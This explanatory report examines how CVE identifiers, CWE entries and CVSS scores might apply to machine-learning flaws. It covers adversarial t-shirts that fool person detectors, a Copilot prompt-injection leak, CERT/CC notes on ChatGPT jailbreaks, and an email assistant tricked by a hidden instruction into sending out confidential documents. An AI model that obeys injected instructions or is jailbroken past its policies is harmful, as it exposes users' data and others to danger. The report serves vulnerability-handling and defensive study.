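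The 2020 rules did not require an owner for a flaw to get an ID, but an ID is more useful when there is one. The ID for a Bluetooth flaw points to the people who maintain the specification, but nobody in particular maintains gradient descent. OpenAI is a CNA for its own products (OpenAI, 2025), so a researcher who finds a flaw in one of them knows who will assess it and who can change the product. The lack of an owner is therefore a good reason to expect less from an ID, but it doesn't show that the flaw isn't a vulnerability.

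The point about unequal exposure is true, but it also applies to ordinary software. A flaw in Windows gets an ID even if some servers lack the configuration that an attacker needs. In pilot guidance, the CVE Program tells AI laboratories that assign IDs not to assign one if untrusted input could reach the flaw only in installations that are unsupported or have no real security relevance. That guidance concerns flaws that AI tools find in software, so it applies here only by analogy, but by that standard the attack on the Tesla would be enough to justify an ID.

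However, the scale is different, because an ID for gradient descent would cover a very large share of the world's neural networks. An advisory for Windows can specify the configuration that exposes a server, but the owner of each neural network would have to work out whether an attacker could influence its inputs.

The objection about patching promptly was a serious practical concern in 2020. The only available fix was to retire the system, so a company that read its own policy strictly might have had to switch off its neural networks. Even so, under rule 7.4.8 a CNA could not refuse an ID for this reason. The CVE Program now states explicitly that CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix is available.

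Official advice on patching has also become less rigid. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported a talk in August by Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads vulnerability response and coordination at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). She told security leaders to think about how to convince their superiors "that not patching something, ever, is an option". CISA has urged private companies to follow its recent directive to federal agencies on which vulnerabilities to put first. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable argued that a CVE record alone isn't enough for an organisation to decide what to fix first. The problem has probably shrunk, but some organisations may still have strict deadlines for anything with a CVE ID.

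Spring and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, that the ID would have no effect. A scanner can identify a version of Apache, but it probably can't detect how a vendor trained a model. Vendors rarely disclose this, and some might claim the choice of algorithm as intellectual property. Staff would have to record the algorithms by hand in their lists of equipment and software. If they didn't, nobody would match the ID to a deployed system, and no patching deadline would begin. In a more hopeful outcome, owners would learn that they run more vulnerable systems than they had realised and reconsider whether they need them or how to protect them.

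The authors could not say whether the CNA rules should change or whether analysts should adjust their intuitions.

### Applying the rules of 2026

The CVE Program has since rewritten the rules, and version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026. The comparison below covers four of the steps.

| Step | 2020 | 2026 | Result for gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier calls the flaw a vulnerability | CNAs must agree | CNAs should agree | Does not apply, because there is no supplier |
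| Security impact | A policy violation should count, and a negative impact may | A flaw without a security impact should not count | Some systems pass and others fail |
| Number of IDs | One if no secure way exists | One if no secure way exists | One, if isolation doesn't count as a secure way |
| The CNA can't reach a clear decision | Largely left to its discretion | It should err on the side of assigning an ID | Favours an ID |

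A new provision, rule 4.2.3, forbids CNAs from deciding whether to assign an ID based solely on the type of technology, and it lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among its examples. CERT/CC therefore could not refuse an ID merely because a flaw concerns AI, but it could still refuse for another reason, such as the lack of a security impact. The idea of technology-neutral assignment dates to version 4.0 in 2024, and three members of the program's board discussed it on the podcast We Speak CVE.

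An algorithm can still have a CVE ID in principle, because rule 4.1.13 allows CNAs to treat changes over time as new vulnerabilities. The rule cites CVE-2004-2761, a case in which advances in computing power made an existing cryptographic algorithm insecure. It also covers "sociotechnical" changes, which could plausibly include the arrival of self-driving cars.

Rule 4.1.6 makes an ID less likely, because under it CNAs generally should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect" detection as a vulnerability. Exceptions include cases where the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or an implementation of it has a specific vulnerability.

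The rule fits security tools best. The researcher in the earlier example, who got 60 in 100 altered files past a malware detector, would probably not receive an ID under it, because a detector that still catches 99 in 100 ordinary malicious files is hard to call fundamentally ineffective. The customer still had good reason to think a promise had been broken. It is less clear whether the rule extends to a camera that detects people, and it fits speech recognition poorly.

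The greatest obstacle is that every CVE record has to name a product that the flaw affects, with details such as its supplier and version. CERT/CC could enter gradient descent as the product, although it has no supplier or version number. This might be possible, since Spring and colleagues had read the 2020 rules as treating protocols and cryptographic algorithms as products. CERT/CC could instead name a particular driving system, but the ID would then cover only a vulnerability in that system, rather than everything trained by gradient descent.

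The current rules thus permit an ID for gradient descent, but the case for one is weaker than it was in 2020. The best remaining argument is the instruction that CNAs err on the side of assignment when a case is unclear. The CVE Program explains that this lets people identify and discuss a "Vulnerability-like" issue, which is close to what the SEI team wanted from an ID. But a CNA that took the product requirement at face value might not find the case unclear.

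### The missing guidance on AI

The CVE Program has a working group on AI, but the group has been slow to produce specific guidance. In January 2025, it was still trying to clarify the program's position on IDs for AI-related vulnerabilities, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). By October, it had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, according to later minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The draft covered problems such as prompt injection and model deserialization bugs, which can let a model file run an attacker's code when a program loads it.

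The working group told the board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The discussion also covered the need for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses or exploits, much the same question that had divided CERT/CC's analysts in 2020. The program does not appear to have published a final version. Its July 2026 forum covered a different subject, the use of AI to find flaws in software.

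NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models, takes a similar view to the working group. It argues that assigning a CVE ID to an individual model is usually the wrong scope, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load the model. NVIDIA has an interest in this answer. It also describes CVE policy only in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, leaving out the broader clause about security policies. But if a single model is too far removed from the harm to have an ID, an algorithm that has trained thousands of models is even further removed.

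## Identifiers for trained models, products and classes of weakness

A trained model is much easier to identify than gradient descent, so Spring and colleagues repeated their thought experiment with CVE IDs assigned to model objects, using the t-shirt as their example.

### The shirt and the two detectors

Earlier researchers had hidden people from a detector by having them hold a patterned piece of cardboard. Cloth is harder to use because it wrinkles as the wearer moves, which distorts the pattern. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed a checkerboard on a shirt, filmed someone moving about in it and tracked the corners of the squares to learn how the fabric deforms. They then had a computer search for a single pattern *δ* that would survive the wrinkles, changes in lighting and angle, and the colour errors of a printer.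 The search was to

minimise over *δ*: (1/*M*) Σ E[*f*(*x′*)] + *λg*(*δ*).

The sum runs over *M* video frames, *x′* is a frame with the pattern on the shirt, and E averages over the random distortions. For YOLOv2, one of the two detectors they attacked, *f* is the highest probability the detector assigns to any person in the frame. The last term keeps the pattern smooth.

Against YOLOv2, the pattern succeeded 74% of the time when the researchers added it to video digitally and 57% when someone wore the printed shirt. The earlier cardboard pattern succeeded only 18% of the time when printed on a shirt.

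Since *f* comes from a particular detector, a pattern that fools one detector may not fool another. Xu and colleagues note that attacks transfer between detectors much less well in the physical world than in digital tests. They therefore searched for a single pattern that would fool both the first detector and a second, Faster R-CNN, giving more weight to whichever still found the person.

Spring and colleagues called the hypothetical ID for this flaw "CVE-tee". Xu and colleagues had not released their code or specified the exact model files, so the SEI team inferred which public files were vulnerable. They chose two models trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled images: the version of Faster R-CNN in torchvision, a library of vision models, and the version of YOLOv2 in the software package darknet. The inference is plausible, but because patterns transfer so poorly, someone should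 test the two files before a CVE record lists them as affected.

CVE-tee is also a single ID for two detectors with different maintainers. Spring and colleagues had said that two browsers with the same type of mistake get separate IDs, and by that reasoning the detectors should too. The researchers used one label for brevity, so it is weak evidence of how many IDs they would have assigned.

### What an ID on a model would add

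Spring and colleagues expected an ID for a model to lead to more specific advice than an ID for gradient descent. An advisory on gradient descent could only suggest general measures, such as changing what the sensor is likely to see, monitoring the system for attacks, or filtering the model's inputs. An advisory on CVE-tee could recommend that the warehouse owner require uniforms and have a guard enforce the rule. It could also recommend infrared cameras and a detector trained on infrared images. A burglar would then need clothes that produce a misleading heat pattern, which are harder to make than a printed shirt.

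Much of this advice is specific because it names an attack, not a model. Infrared cameras would be equally sensible for other detectors that rely on visible light, and an advisory about gradient descent could also have recommended them if it had described the t-shirt.

The clearer benefit is that a model has a version, so staff can record that an alarm uses a certain file from torchvision. Spring and colleagues say that organisations often leave models out of their inventories, but that models would be easier to identify than algorithms. A scanner could recognise an exact copy of a model by its hash, but it would miss a slightly altered copy with the same flaw, because changing a single weight changes the hash.

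A model version that exists for an hour during training doesn't need an ID, because it is gone before anyone could respond to a notice about it. The YOLOv2 files in the example, by contrast, had been available since 2016.

### Copies and discouraged researchers

A popular model soon exists in many versions. The creators of Faster R-CNN published it in 2015 with MATLAB code and later released a Python version. Other programmers wrote versions for PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras, and many of the available model files were trained on the COCO dataset. Spring and colleagues thought these models might be similar enough to share an ID, but that tracking them and their derivatives would be difficult.

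The name doesn't show whether the files are similar enough to share a record. Two files trained separately on the same images have different weights, and a shirt that defeats one may not defeat the other. Deciding which files belong in the record could therefore require physically testing each one.

According to research that Spring and colleagues cite, all trained models were vulnerable to an attacker who knew how their developers had defended them. If trained models received CVE IDs, every ML system would therefore have an open one from the day of its release. The SEI team saw some merit in this, because it would warn people to think carefully before using a model where security matters. But the warning would not help an operator choose between two detectors, because it would apply to both.

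The IDs could also make researchers less willing to share models. A researcher who gives away a detector may see a CVE ID as a mark against her work and keep her next detector private. She may also think the ID is pointless, since nobody can tell her which lines of code to change. Spring and colleagues offer no data on how likely this is. They take some encouragement from medical devices, where manufacturers and security teams gradually built working relationships, partly under pressure from regulators. The comparison is only modestly reassuring about free models, because researchers can stop sharing them more easily than manufacturers can stop selling devices.

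### Face ID as a possible precedent

A CNA may already have assigned an ID to a flaw in a trained model. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019) lists CVE-2019-8760, a flaw that let someone unlock an iPhone with a 3D model of its owner's face. Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Spring and colleagues called this a possible case of their scenario, but Apple had not released enough detail for them to study it.

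The entry shows that a vendor will use a CVE ID for a flaw whose remedy is a better model. It is a weaker precedent for giving the model itself an ID, because *CVE-2019-8760* (2019), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the affected product as the iPhone's operating system before version 13.0 and classifies the flaw as an authentication problem.

Face ID was also an unusually easy case. The security policy, that only the enrolled user's face should unlock the phone, was obvious. Apple controlled the model, the operating system and the update that delivered the improvement. But the publisher of a free object detector may never have promised that it would detect burglars, and can't update the alarms that other companies built with it.

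A later example involves Windows Hello, Microsoft's facial and fingerprint login. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644*, a page on a threat-tracking site, describes a flaw that lets a local attacker impersonate a user with adversarial inputs. The affected product is again the operating system, Windows 10 version 1809. Both records fit the position in NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, even though the Face ID fix involved changing a model.

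### How many IDs there would be

Spring and colleagues estimated that IDs for model objects would add no more than several hundred records a year. The CVE Program assigned about 20,000 IDs in 2019, so 500 more would have been a 2.5% increase.

The total has since grown to 327,000 CVE records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). FIRST forecast 50,000 new records for 2026, and Jerry Gamblin of Cisco forecast 70,135. Five hundred model IDs would be 1% of the lower forecast and about 0.7% of the higher one. Cybersecurity Dive reported that GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 IDs by August.

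The estimate of several hundred is harder to defend. Spring and colleagues didn't explain how they reached it, but they did cite a tracker with over 1,900 papers on adversarial examples since 2014, or roughly 300 a year. The estimate is about right if each paper leads to one or two IDs, but far too low if every vulnerable model gets its own. Hugging Face has hosted more than a million models since 2024, and giving IDs to just 1% of a million models would produce 10,000. In the 2020 paper, they also predicted "several orders of magnitude" more IDs for models than for algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with a total in the hundreds.

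So the number of records depends almost entirely on the counting rule. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record participants saying that their workloads had risen sharply and that separating useful findings from noise took more effort than before. Large numbers of records for near-copies would add to that work.

In mid-2026, *CWE-1039*, a page on the lookup site cve.yack.one, listed only three CVE records under the main CWE entry for adversarial inputs. One was for Aidex, an application that let logged-in users list other people's credentials in versions before 1.7. The true number of adversarial cases is probably higher, because analysts file some under other entries, as they did with Face ID. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of several AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into ordinary, supply-chain and adversarial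 flaws, which doesn't depend on analysts having chosen the right CWE entry.

### Records for a whole class

CWE entries avoid the counting problem because nobody has to write one for each product. Several CERT/CC analysts said that the gradient descent flaw belonged in CWE, which already had a suitable entry. MITRE's *CWE-1039*, first published in 2018, covers products that use machine learning to recognise things such as images or sounds but don't properly handle inputs altered to cause a wrong answer. Spring and colleagues noted that either an algorithm or a model could be an example of this weakness.

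They also expected more entries. Researchers at Microsoft, Harvard and elsewhere had listed eleven ways in which attackers could make ML systems fail, including poisoning the training data and stealing the model. CWE-1039 matched one of them, so the SEI team thought at least ten further entries were needed. MITRE has since added three that it considers specific to AI, and they follow a different plan:

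| Entry | Year added | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | 2018 | The product doesn't properly handle inputs crafted to make it recognise the wrong thing |
| CWE-1426 | 2024 | The product doesn't properly check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy |
| CWE-1427 | 2024 | The product builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the developer's instructions from a user's input |
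| CWE-1434 | 2025 | The product runs a generative model with settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs |

MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* says progress has been slow partly because people still find it difficult to distinguish attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. Data poisoning, for example, is an attack, so a CWE entry would have to name the developer's mistake behind it, perhaps a failure to check where the training data came from. Of the 17 weaknesses MITRE lists as relevant to AI products, 13 are ordinary software mistakes such as missing authorisation checks. This agrees with what the CVE working group on AI told the CVE Board.

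The three newer entries mostly describe how a product uses a model, which gives a developer something to change. The clearest case is MITRE's *CWE-1434*, which gives the example of a coding assistant with its "temperature", a setting that controls the randomness of its output, at 1.5 instead of the default of 1. The higher temperature makes the assistant more likely to recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker who predicts one of the invented names can publish a malicious package under it, and a user who runs the assistant's code will install it. Lowering the temperature reduces the risk without eliminating it. The entry depends on an "unacceptably high rate" of errors, so it has the same difficulty as an error-rate policy. MITRE says nobody can work out the best temperature in advance, and it had found no clear example among CVE records when it added the entry.

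CWE-1427, on prompt injection, is more debatable. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a European vulnerability database, shows that MITRE treats it as a kind of command injection, in which a program passes on an attacker's text as a command. The definition attributes the failure to how the product builds its prompts, which suggests that a better prompt would prevent it. David C of the NCSC warned against expecting this. The entry still helps developers find places where untrusted text enters a prompt, but those who follow it can't assume that the problem is gone.

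The boundaries between the entries are also unclear. MITRE revised CWE-1039 in April 2025, and the entry now covers chatbots and describes jailbreaks as "better known as prompt injection attacks". This description merges two attacks with different victims. An analyst with a jailbreak report could reasonably choose CWE-1039 for the crafted input or CWE-1426 for the unchecked output. MITRE advises looking for the original mistake before using CWE-1039, but some analysts seem to apply the entry loosely. GCVE's *CWE-1039* includes a flaw in Snort, a Cisco engine for inspecting network traffic. The flaw's summary describes a way around configured policies and doesn't mention a trained model.

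### A product with an ID and a jailbreak without one

For generative models, prompt injection is the clearest example of the difference between a class of weakness and an instance of it. In 2025, Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents and email. The flaw could disclose information to an outsider. CWE-1427 describes the general weakness, while the CVE record identifies the vendor, the product and the particular breach of confidentiality. Microsoft could fix the flaw on its own servers even though language models remained open to prompt injection.

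CERT/CC made a different choice for a jailbreak. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), numbered VU#733789, appeared on 30 January 2025, about six weeks after CERT/CC notified OpenAI. CERT/CC calls the jailbreak a vulnerability and says that OpenAI has mitigated it. There was little doubt that the jailbreak broke policy, because in CERT/CC's tests ChatGPT removed the prompt with a message that it violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway.

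The note describes two vulnerabilities, one of which an attacker could exploit without logging in. Neither has a CVE ID. The machine-readable version that CERT/CC released in July 2026 still lists only CERT/CC's own number for both.

CERT/CC didn't explain why VU#733789 has no CVE ID. It is a CNA and had already accepted that the behaviour was a vulnerability, so it could have considered assigning one. Ten months later, OpenAI published a policy for assigning IDs, which covers technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data. The Copilot flaw would fit such wording easily, but a jailbreak that only displays forbidden text to the person who asked for it would not. People can refer to the jailbreak as VU#733789, but tools that search by CVE ID won't find it.

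### A working rule and its limits

The most useful test in the 2020 paper is whether someone can fix one flaw without fixing the other. It comes from ordinary software, where CNAs already use it to count vulnerabilities. It can be extended into a workable rule for what an ID should name. The ID should be attached to the product whose maintainer can stop the violation by changing that product, and two products that need separate changes should have separate IDs. If the behaviour is common to a technique and no maintainer is responsible for it, it should have a CWE entry instead.

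Under this rule, the Face ID flaw belongs to Apple's operating system and the Copilot flaw to Microsoft's service. Gradient descent gets a CWE entry. If a company sells the warehouse alarm as a finished product, the t-shirt flaw belongs to that product, because the company could add a heat sensor without waiting for a new detector. If the warehouse owner assembled the alarm from free parts, he has a vulnerable system but no product that could be given an ID.

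The rule works badly when nobody knows what the fix will be. If researchers eventually defeat adversarial clothing with a new training method, the flaw would resemble one in a protocol and could have a single ID. If each developer instead has to collect better images for his own detector, it would resemble the bugs in two browsers. Under the 2020 CVE rules, CNAs that were unsure whether flaws were independent were to start with one ID, since splitting a record is easier than merging two. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't settle whether the flaws are independent.

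New attacks also make it unclear when a flaw needs a new ID. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes t-shirts, skirts and dresses made from cloth that hides the wearer from many angles. Earlier patterns often failed when the camera's angle changed. In ordinary software, a second way to exploit the same bug doesn't get a second ID, because one patch stops both. A developer who retrains a detector on pictures of Xu's shirt, however, may find that it still misses someone in Hu's dress. Read literally, the test would count these as two vulnerabilities, and would count another for each new pattern that worked. It is more sensible to give the detector one ID for missing people in adversarial clothing, and to treat the patterns as different exploits. The record would then stay open until the detector also resisted patterns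 that hadn't been designed yet.

Applying the rule can also obscure a common cause. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes prompts that worked with the same wording on services from several vendors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Each vendor would have to change its own service, which suggests separate IDs, but CERT/CC issued one note and wrote of "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems". The vendors' fixes may not be fully separate either, because Microsoft has used OpenAI's models in Copilot. If OpenAI repairs the model, Microsoft may get the repair too, but if OpenAI only adds a filter to ChatGPT, Microsoft has to make its own fix.

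Assigning IDs to copies of a downloadable model is even harder. Suppose three companies use the same detector, and its developer publishes corrected weights. The first company uses the original file and can replace it. The second converted the file to another format and can do the same with the new one. Both copies can share the developer's ID. The third company trained the old file further on its own pictures, so it has to repeat that training on the new weights, which may bring the flaw back. Its detector may need a separate ID, but nobody can tell until the company has retrained the model and tested it against the shirt.

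## Scoring severity with CVSS

After a report is given or refused an identifier, an analyst usually rates the severity of the flaw. The common tool is CVSS, a 0-to-10 scale. FIRST owns it and publishes the rules. A score of 9.0 or more is "critical", 7.0 to 8.9 is "high", 4.0 to 6.9 is "medium", and 0.1 to 3.9 is "low".

Spring and colleagues used CVSS version 3.1, the current version in 2020, to score CERT/CC's note on gradient descent. They got the maximum score but did not believe it was accurate.

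### How to calculate a base score

FIRST divides the metrics of CVSS version 3.1 into three groups. Base metrics describe the characteristics of a vulnerability that stay the same over time and in every installation. Temporal metrics adjust the score for characteristics that change over time, such as whether attack code is available. An operator can use environmental metrics to adjust the score again for her own installation. Organisations typically publish only the base score.

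To get a base score, an analyst picks a value for each of eight metrics. All but one of the metrics have numerical weights:

| Metric | What the analyst asks | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close must the attacker get? | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
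| Privileges required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for the last two if scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | Must another person do something first? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Can the attack affect components under a different security authority? | Unchanged or changed, which selects the formula |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | How much of each does the victim lose? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

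The first four weights give the exploitability:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The last three give an impact sub-score, ISS:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

If the scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × ISS, and the base score is impact plus exploitability. If the scope changes, the impact is 7.52(ISS − 0.029) − 3.25(ISS − 0.02)¹⁵, and the base score is 1.08 times the sum of impact and exploitability. In both cases, the analyst caps the score at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit.

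The constants in the CVSS formula come from human judgments of severity rather than from measurement. A working group at FIRST assigned metric values to real vulnerabilities, sorted them into severity levels, and then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced the sorting. The group accepted deviations of up to 0.5, so a combination of metric values it considered "high" may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

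### A score of 10.0 for gradient descent

A base score assumes the "reasonable worst case" across the places where people deploy a product. With that instruction in mind, Spring and colleagues chose these values for VU#425163:

- Attack vector: network, because an attacker could plausibly force a misclassification remotely.
- Attack complexity: low, because attackers can automate the attack.
- Privileges required: none, because the attacker may be able to submit inputs without logging in.
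- User interaction: none.
- Scope: changed, because misleading the model can change the behaviour of the car or robot that contains it.
- Confidentiality: none, which they set aside for the sake of argument.
- Integrity: high, because the Microsoft and Harvard list of failures would class this kind of misclassification as a failure of integrity.
- Availability: high, because forcing a Tesla to change lanes could, in a reasonable worst case, crash it.

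In the compact notation of CVSS, called a vector string, this is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:N/I:H/A:H. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.887. The ISS is 1 − (1 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 0.8064, which gives an impact of 5.758. The sum of exploitability and impact, multiplied by 1.08, is 10.42, which is capped at 10.0. Since the total is already over the cap, adding a loss of confidentiality wouldn't change the score.

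### The same flaw in a photo service

Suppose a website lets anyone upload holiday photographs without an account, and a model trained by gradient descent sorts them into albums. An attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the model sorts it with the cats. The attack is as easy as before, but it affects nothing outside the website, doesn't stop the website from running, and does only slight damage to its data.

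The vector string is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N. The exploitability is still 3.887. The ISS is only 0.22, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412. The exploitability and impact add up to 5.299, which rounds up to 5.3, a "medium" score.

All of the 4.7-point gap comes from the consequences. Setting the scope to unchanged lowers the score from 10.0 to 9.1, setting availability to none then lowers it to 7.5, and reducing integrity from high to low brings it to 5.3. The size of each step depends on the order, because the formula isn't a simple sum. Changing availability first, for instance, lowers the score by 1.4 points instead of 1.6.

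The values that differ depend on what someone does with the model's answer, and nobody can find that out by studying gradient descent. A browser also has many different users, but an engineer can estimate the worst thing a browser bug allows, which is often that the attacker can do whatever the browser can do on that machine. The Face ID flaw had an even clearer worst case, since the model was used only to decide who could unlock the phone. Gradient descent has no single use like this, and Spring and colleagues say that "reasonable" is hard to bound for an algorithm with so many uses.

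A general-purpose model is only a little easier to score. The publisher of a free object detector knows that it finds people in pictures, but not whether a shop will use it to count customers or a carmaker will use it to decide when to brake. Spring and colleagues expected worst-case reasoning to make nearly every vulnerability in a trained model "critical", and they worried about the friction if many such reports arrived at once. Such scores would not help a security team decide which models to look at first.

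### How much of the 10.0 is the fault of CVSS

Spring and colleagues thought the score was probably unreasonable, or at least out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities. They could not say whether the flaw was exceptionally bad or CVSS was unsuited to it, but they guessed the latter, because people had already complained that CVSS worked badly for industrial control systems, medical devices and robots. In its coverage of the release of version 3.1, SecurityWeek also reported that specialists in healthcare and industrial systems had long found some CVSS scores misleading.

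The guess is partly right, but some of the 10.0 comes from the choice of values. The assumption of a remote attacker fits a web service that accepts images from anyone. The assumption of a car crash comes from the Tesla attack, which required stickers on the road. Together, the values describe a car that a stranger could crash over the internet by sending it a picture, which the Tesla experiment did not demonstrate.

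The definitions in version 3.1 also leave room to dispute the values for the car on its own:

- **Scope.** FIRST says that a component's security scope includes other components that serve only that component. A classifier that works solely for the car's steering software is arguably inside the car's scope, in which case the scope hasn't changed.
- **Availability.** This metric is about whether the affected component still works. FIRST lists threats to life among the factors outside CVSS, although organisations may consider them separately. A crashed car is certainly out of service, so "high" isn't absurd, but Spring and colleagues are really using availability as a substitute for injury.
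- **Attack vector.** None of the four values suits a sticker. "Physical" means that the attacker has to touch or manipulate the vulnerable component, whereas the stickers touch only the road. "Local" is for attackers who can read, write or run things on the machine, or who get a user to do it for them. "Physical" is probably nearer, since the attacker has to be there in person.

If an analyst accepts these objections one after another, the score falls quickly:

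| Reading of the Tesla attack | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The values that Spring and colleagues chose | 10.0 | Critical |
| The classifier and the car share a security scope | 9.1 | Critical |
| In addition, a crash doesn't count as lost availability | 7.5 | High |
| In addition, the attack vector is physical | 4.6 | Medium |

An attack that could kill the people in a car would score lower than a misclassified photograph of a dog, which is at least as strange as the first result. This result is better evidence against version 3.1 than the score of 10.0, because it comes from a stricter reading of the rules.

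### The reply from environmental metrics

A defender of CVSS could answer that nobody should expect one base score to suit both the car and the photo service. FIRST tells operators to supplement the base score with environmental metrics, which are meant to account for such differences between systems.

The operator of the photo service starts from the published 10.0 and changes scope to unchanged, integrity to low and availability to none. Her environmental score is 5.3, the same as if she had scored her own website from the beginning. If she also records that integrity matters little to her business, the formula halves its weight and the score drops to 4.6.

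Temporal metrics can lower a base score of 10.0 only to 8.0, even at their most favourable values. If attack code exists only as a proof of concept and the only remedy is an unofficial workaround, the score is 9.2.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, the operator has to know that her system contains a model trained by gradient descent, and many inventories wouldn't list it. Second, someone has to assess severity beyond the base score. Spring and colleagues note that the CVSS rules forbid setting priorities by the base score alone, yet many organisations treat it as an important factor.

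It is also unclear what the base score contributes for gradient descent, because the operator has to replace every value that distinguishes a dangerous case from a harmless one, and so does most of the analysis herself. For a bug in a mail server, the base score is already informative and environmental metrics correct it. Spring and colleagues thought it would be easier to adapt SSVC, a method that yields an action instead of a score.

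A scorer could instead publish several base scores. FIRST's user guide for version 3.1 allows this when a vulnerability affects several product versions, platforms or operating systems. A detector's publisher could extend the idea to uses, giving one score for driving and another for sorting pictures. This would make the assumptions visible, but it would cover only the uses the publisher had thought of.

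### Chatbots and assistants

Language models cause a different problem, because even analysts who agree about the deployment can choose different values.

A jailbreak might make a public chatbot give instructions for building a weapon. The attacker doesn't have to log in, as with one of the two vulnerabilities in CERT/CC's note on ChatGPT, so attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction all take their most severe values. The impact is harder to score. The attacker learns no secrets belonging to the vendor's customers, and the chatbot keeps working, so only integrity could be affected. One analyst may say that no data has changed and choose "none", which gives a score of 0. Another may call it a limited loss of trustworthy output and choose "low", which gives 5.3. A third may choose "high", which gives 7.5, because FIRST's definition includes "a complete loss of protection".

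NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that the database doesn't assess vector strings with no impact, because the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability requires some effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVD therefore wouldn't assess the first analyst's score, and the old argument about whether a jailbreak violates a *security* policy becomes an argument about one metric. None of the three scores reflects how dangerous the instructions are to other people, because version 3.1 has no metric for that.

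Prompt injection is easier to score when it leaks data. Suppose an outsider emails a company, hiding an instruction in the message, and an employee's email assistant sends confidential documents back. Confidentiality is clearly high. But the attack may work only after the employee asks the assistant to summarise her inbox, and analysts can disagree about whether such routine use counts as user interaction. They can also disagree about whether the assistant and the document store are under one security authority. The combinations give these scores:

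| | Same security authority | Different security authorities |
|---|---|---|
| No user interaction | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| User interaction required | 6.5 | 7.4 |

These differences are smaller than those for the jailbreak, but they can still move the flaw between "medium" and "high". Ordinary software has borderline cases too, but the assistant is hard to score mainly because it is designed to act on text from one place with permissions that belong to another.

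### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaced the formula with scores based on expert comparisons. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 groups, asked experts to compare examples from them, and ordered the groups by severity. A calculator looks up the group's score and adjusts it slightly for the exact values. FIRST thanks Householder as one of the contributors.

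Version 4.0 removes the scope metric, which is the change that matters most for trained models. The analyst instead rates confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent" systems the attack also affects. Someone scoring a free object detector could record a serious loss of integrity in the detector and, separately, the worst effects on systems that rely on its answers. A reader can then see how much of the severity depends on downstream effects.

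CVSS doesn't specify which downstream system the scorer should assume, and the base score still assumes a reasonable worst case. The boundary between the vulnerable system and the downstream one can also move, because FIRST treats a system that serves only one other system as part of it, such as a database used solely by a smart speaker. A classifier built exclusively for one car would therefore belong to the same vulnerable system as the car, while the same classifier offered for general download probably would not.

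Version 4.0 deals more directly with the crash because it has a value called Safety, for vulnerabilities whose exploitation can predictably cause a major injury or worse to at least one person. A supplier can mark safety effects as "present", but only in a supplemental metric, which never alters the score. Safety affects the score only when the operator sets it in the environmental metrics. Without that, a flaw can't reach the highest of the three levels for effects on subsequent systems.

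This division of labour suits machine learning fairly well. The carmaker knows that people ride in the car and can set the Safety metric, the photo service has no reason to set it, and the detector's publisher doesn't have to guess. An attack on a car no longer has to be scored as a loss of availability. But the approach again depends on the operator. If the carmaker looks only at the supplier's base score, that score doesn't account for injuries to passengers.

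Version 4.0 also has higher defaults for operators who fill in nothing. An unspecified need for integrity counts as high, up from medium in version 3.1, and if the operator has no information about attacks, the score is calculated as if attackers were already exploiting the flaw. These defaults are cautious, but they won't help a team whose models all look critical.

Version 4.0 distinguishes passive from active user interaction, and an employee who asks for a summary of her inbox fits the passive value well. It also separates defences that an attacker has to defeat from conditions that make an attack succeed only some of the time. The second distinction matters for the adversarial t-shirt, which often failed. Under version 3.1, an analyst had to decide whether its results counted as "repeatable success". With version 4.0, the analyst could record wrinkled cloth and a bad camera angle under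 the new Attack Requirements metric, although FIRST's examples involve the timing of programs and access to network traffic.

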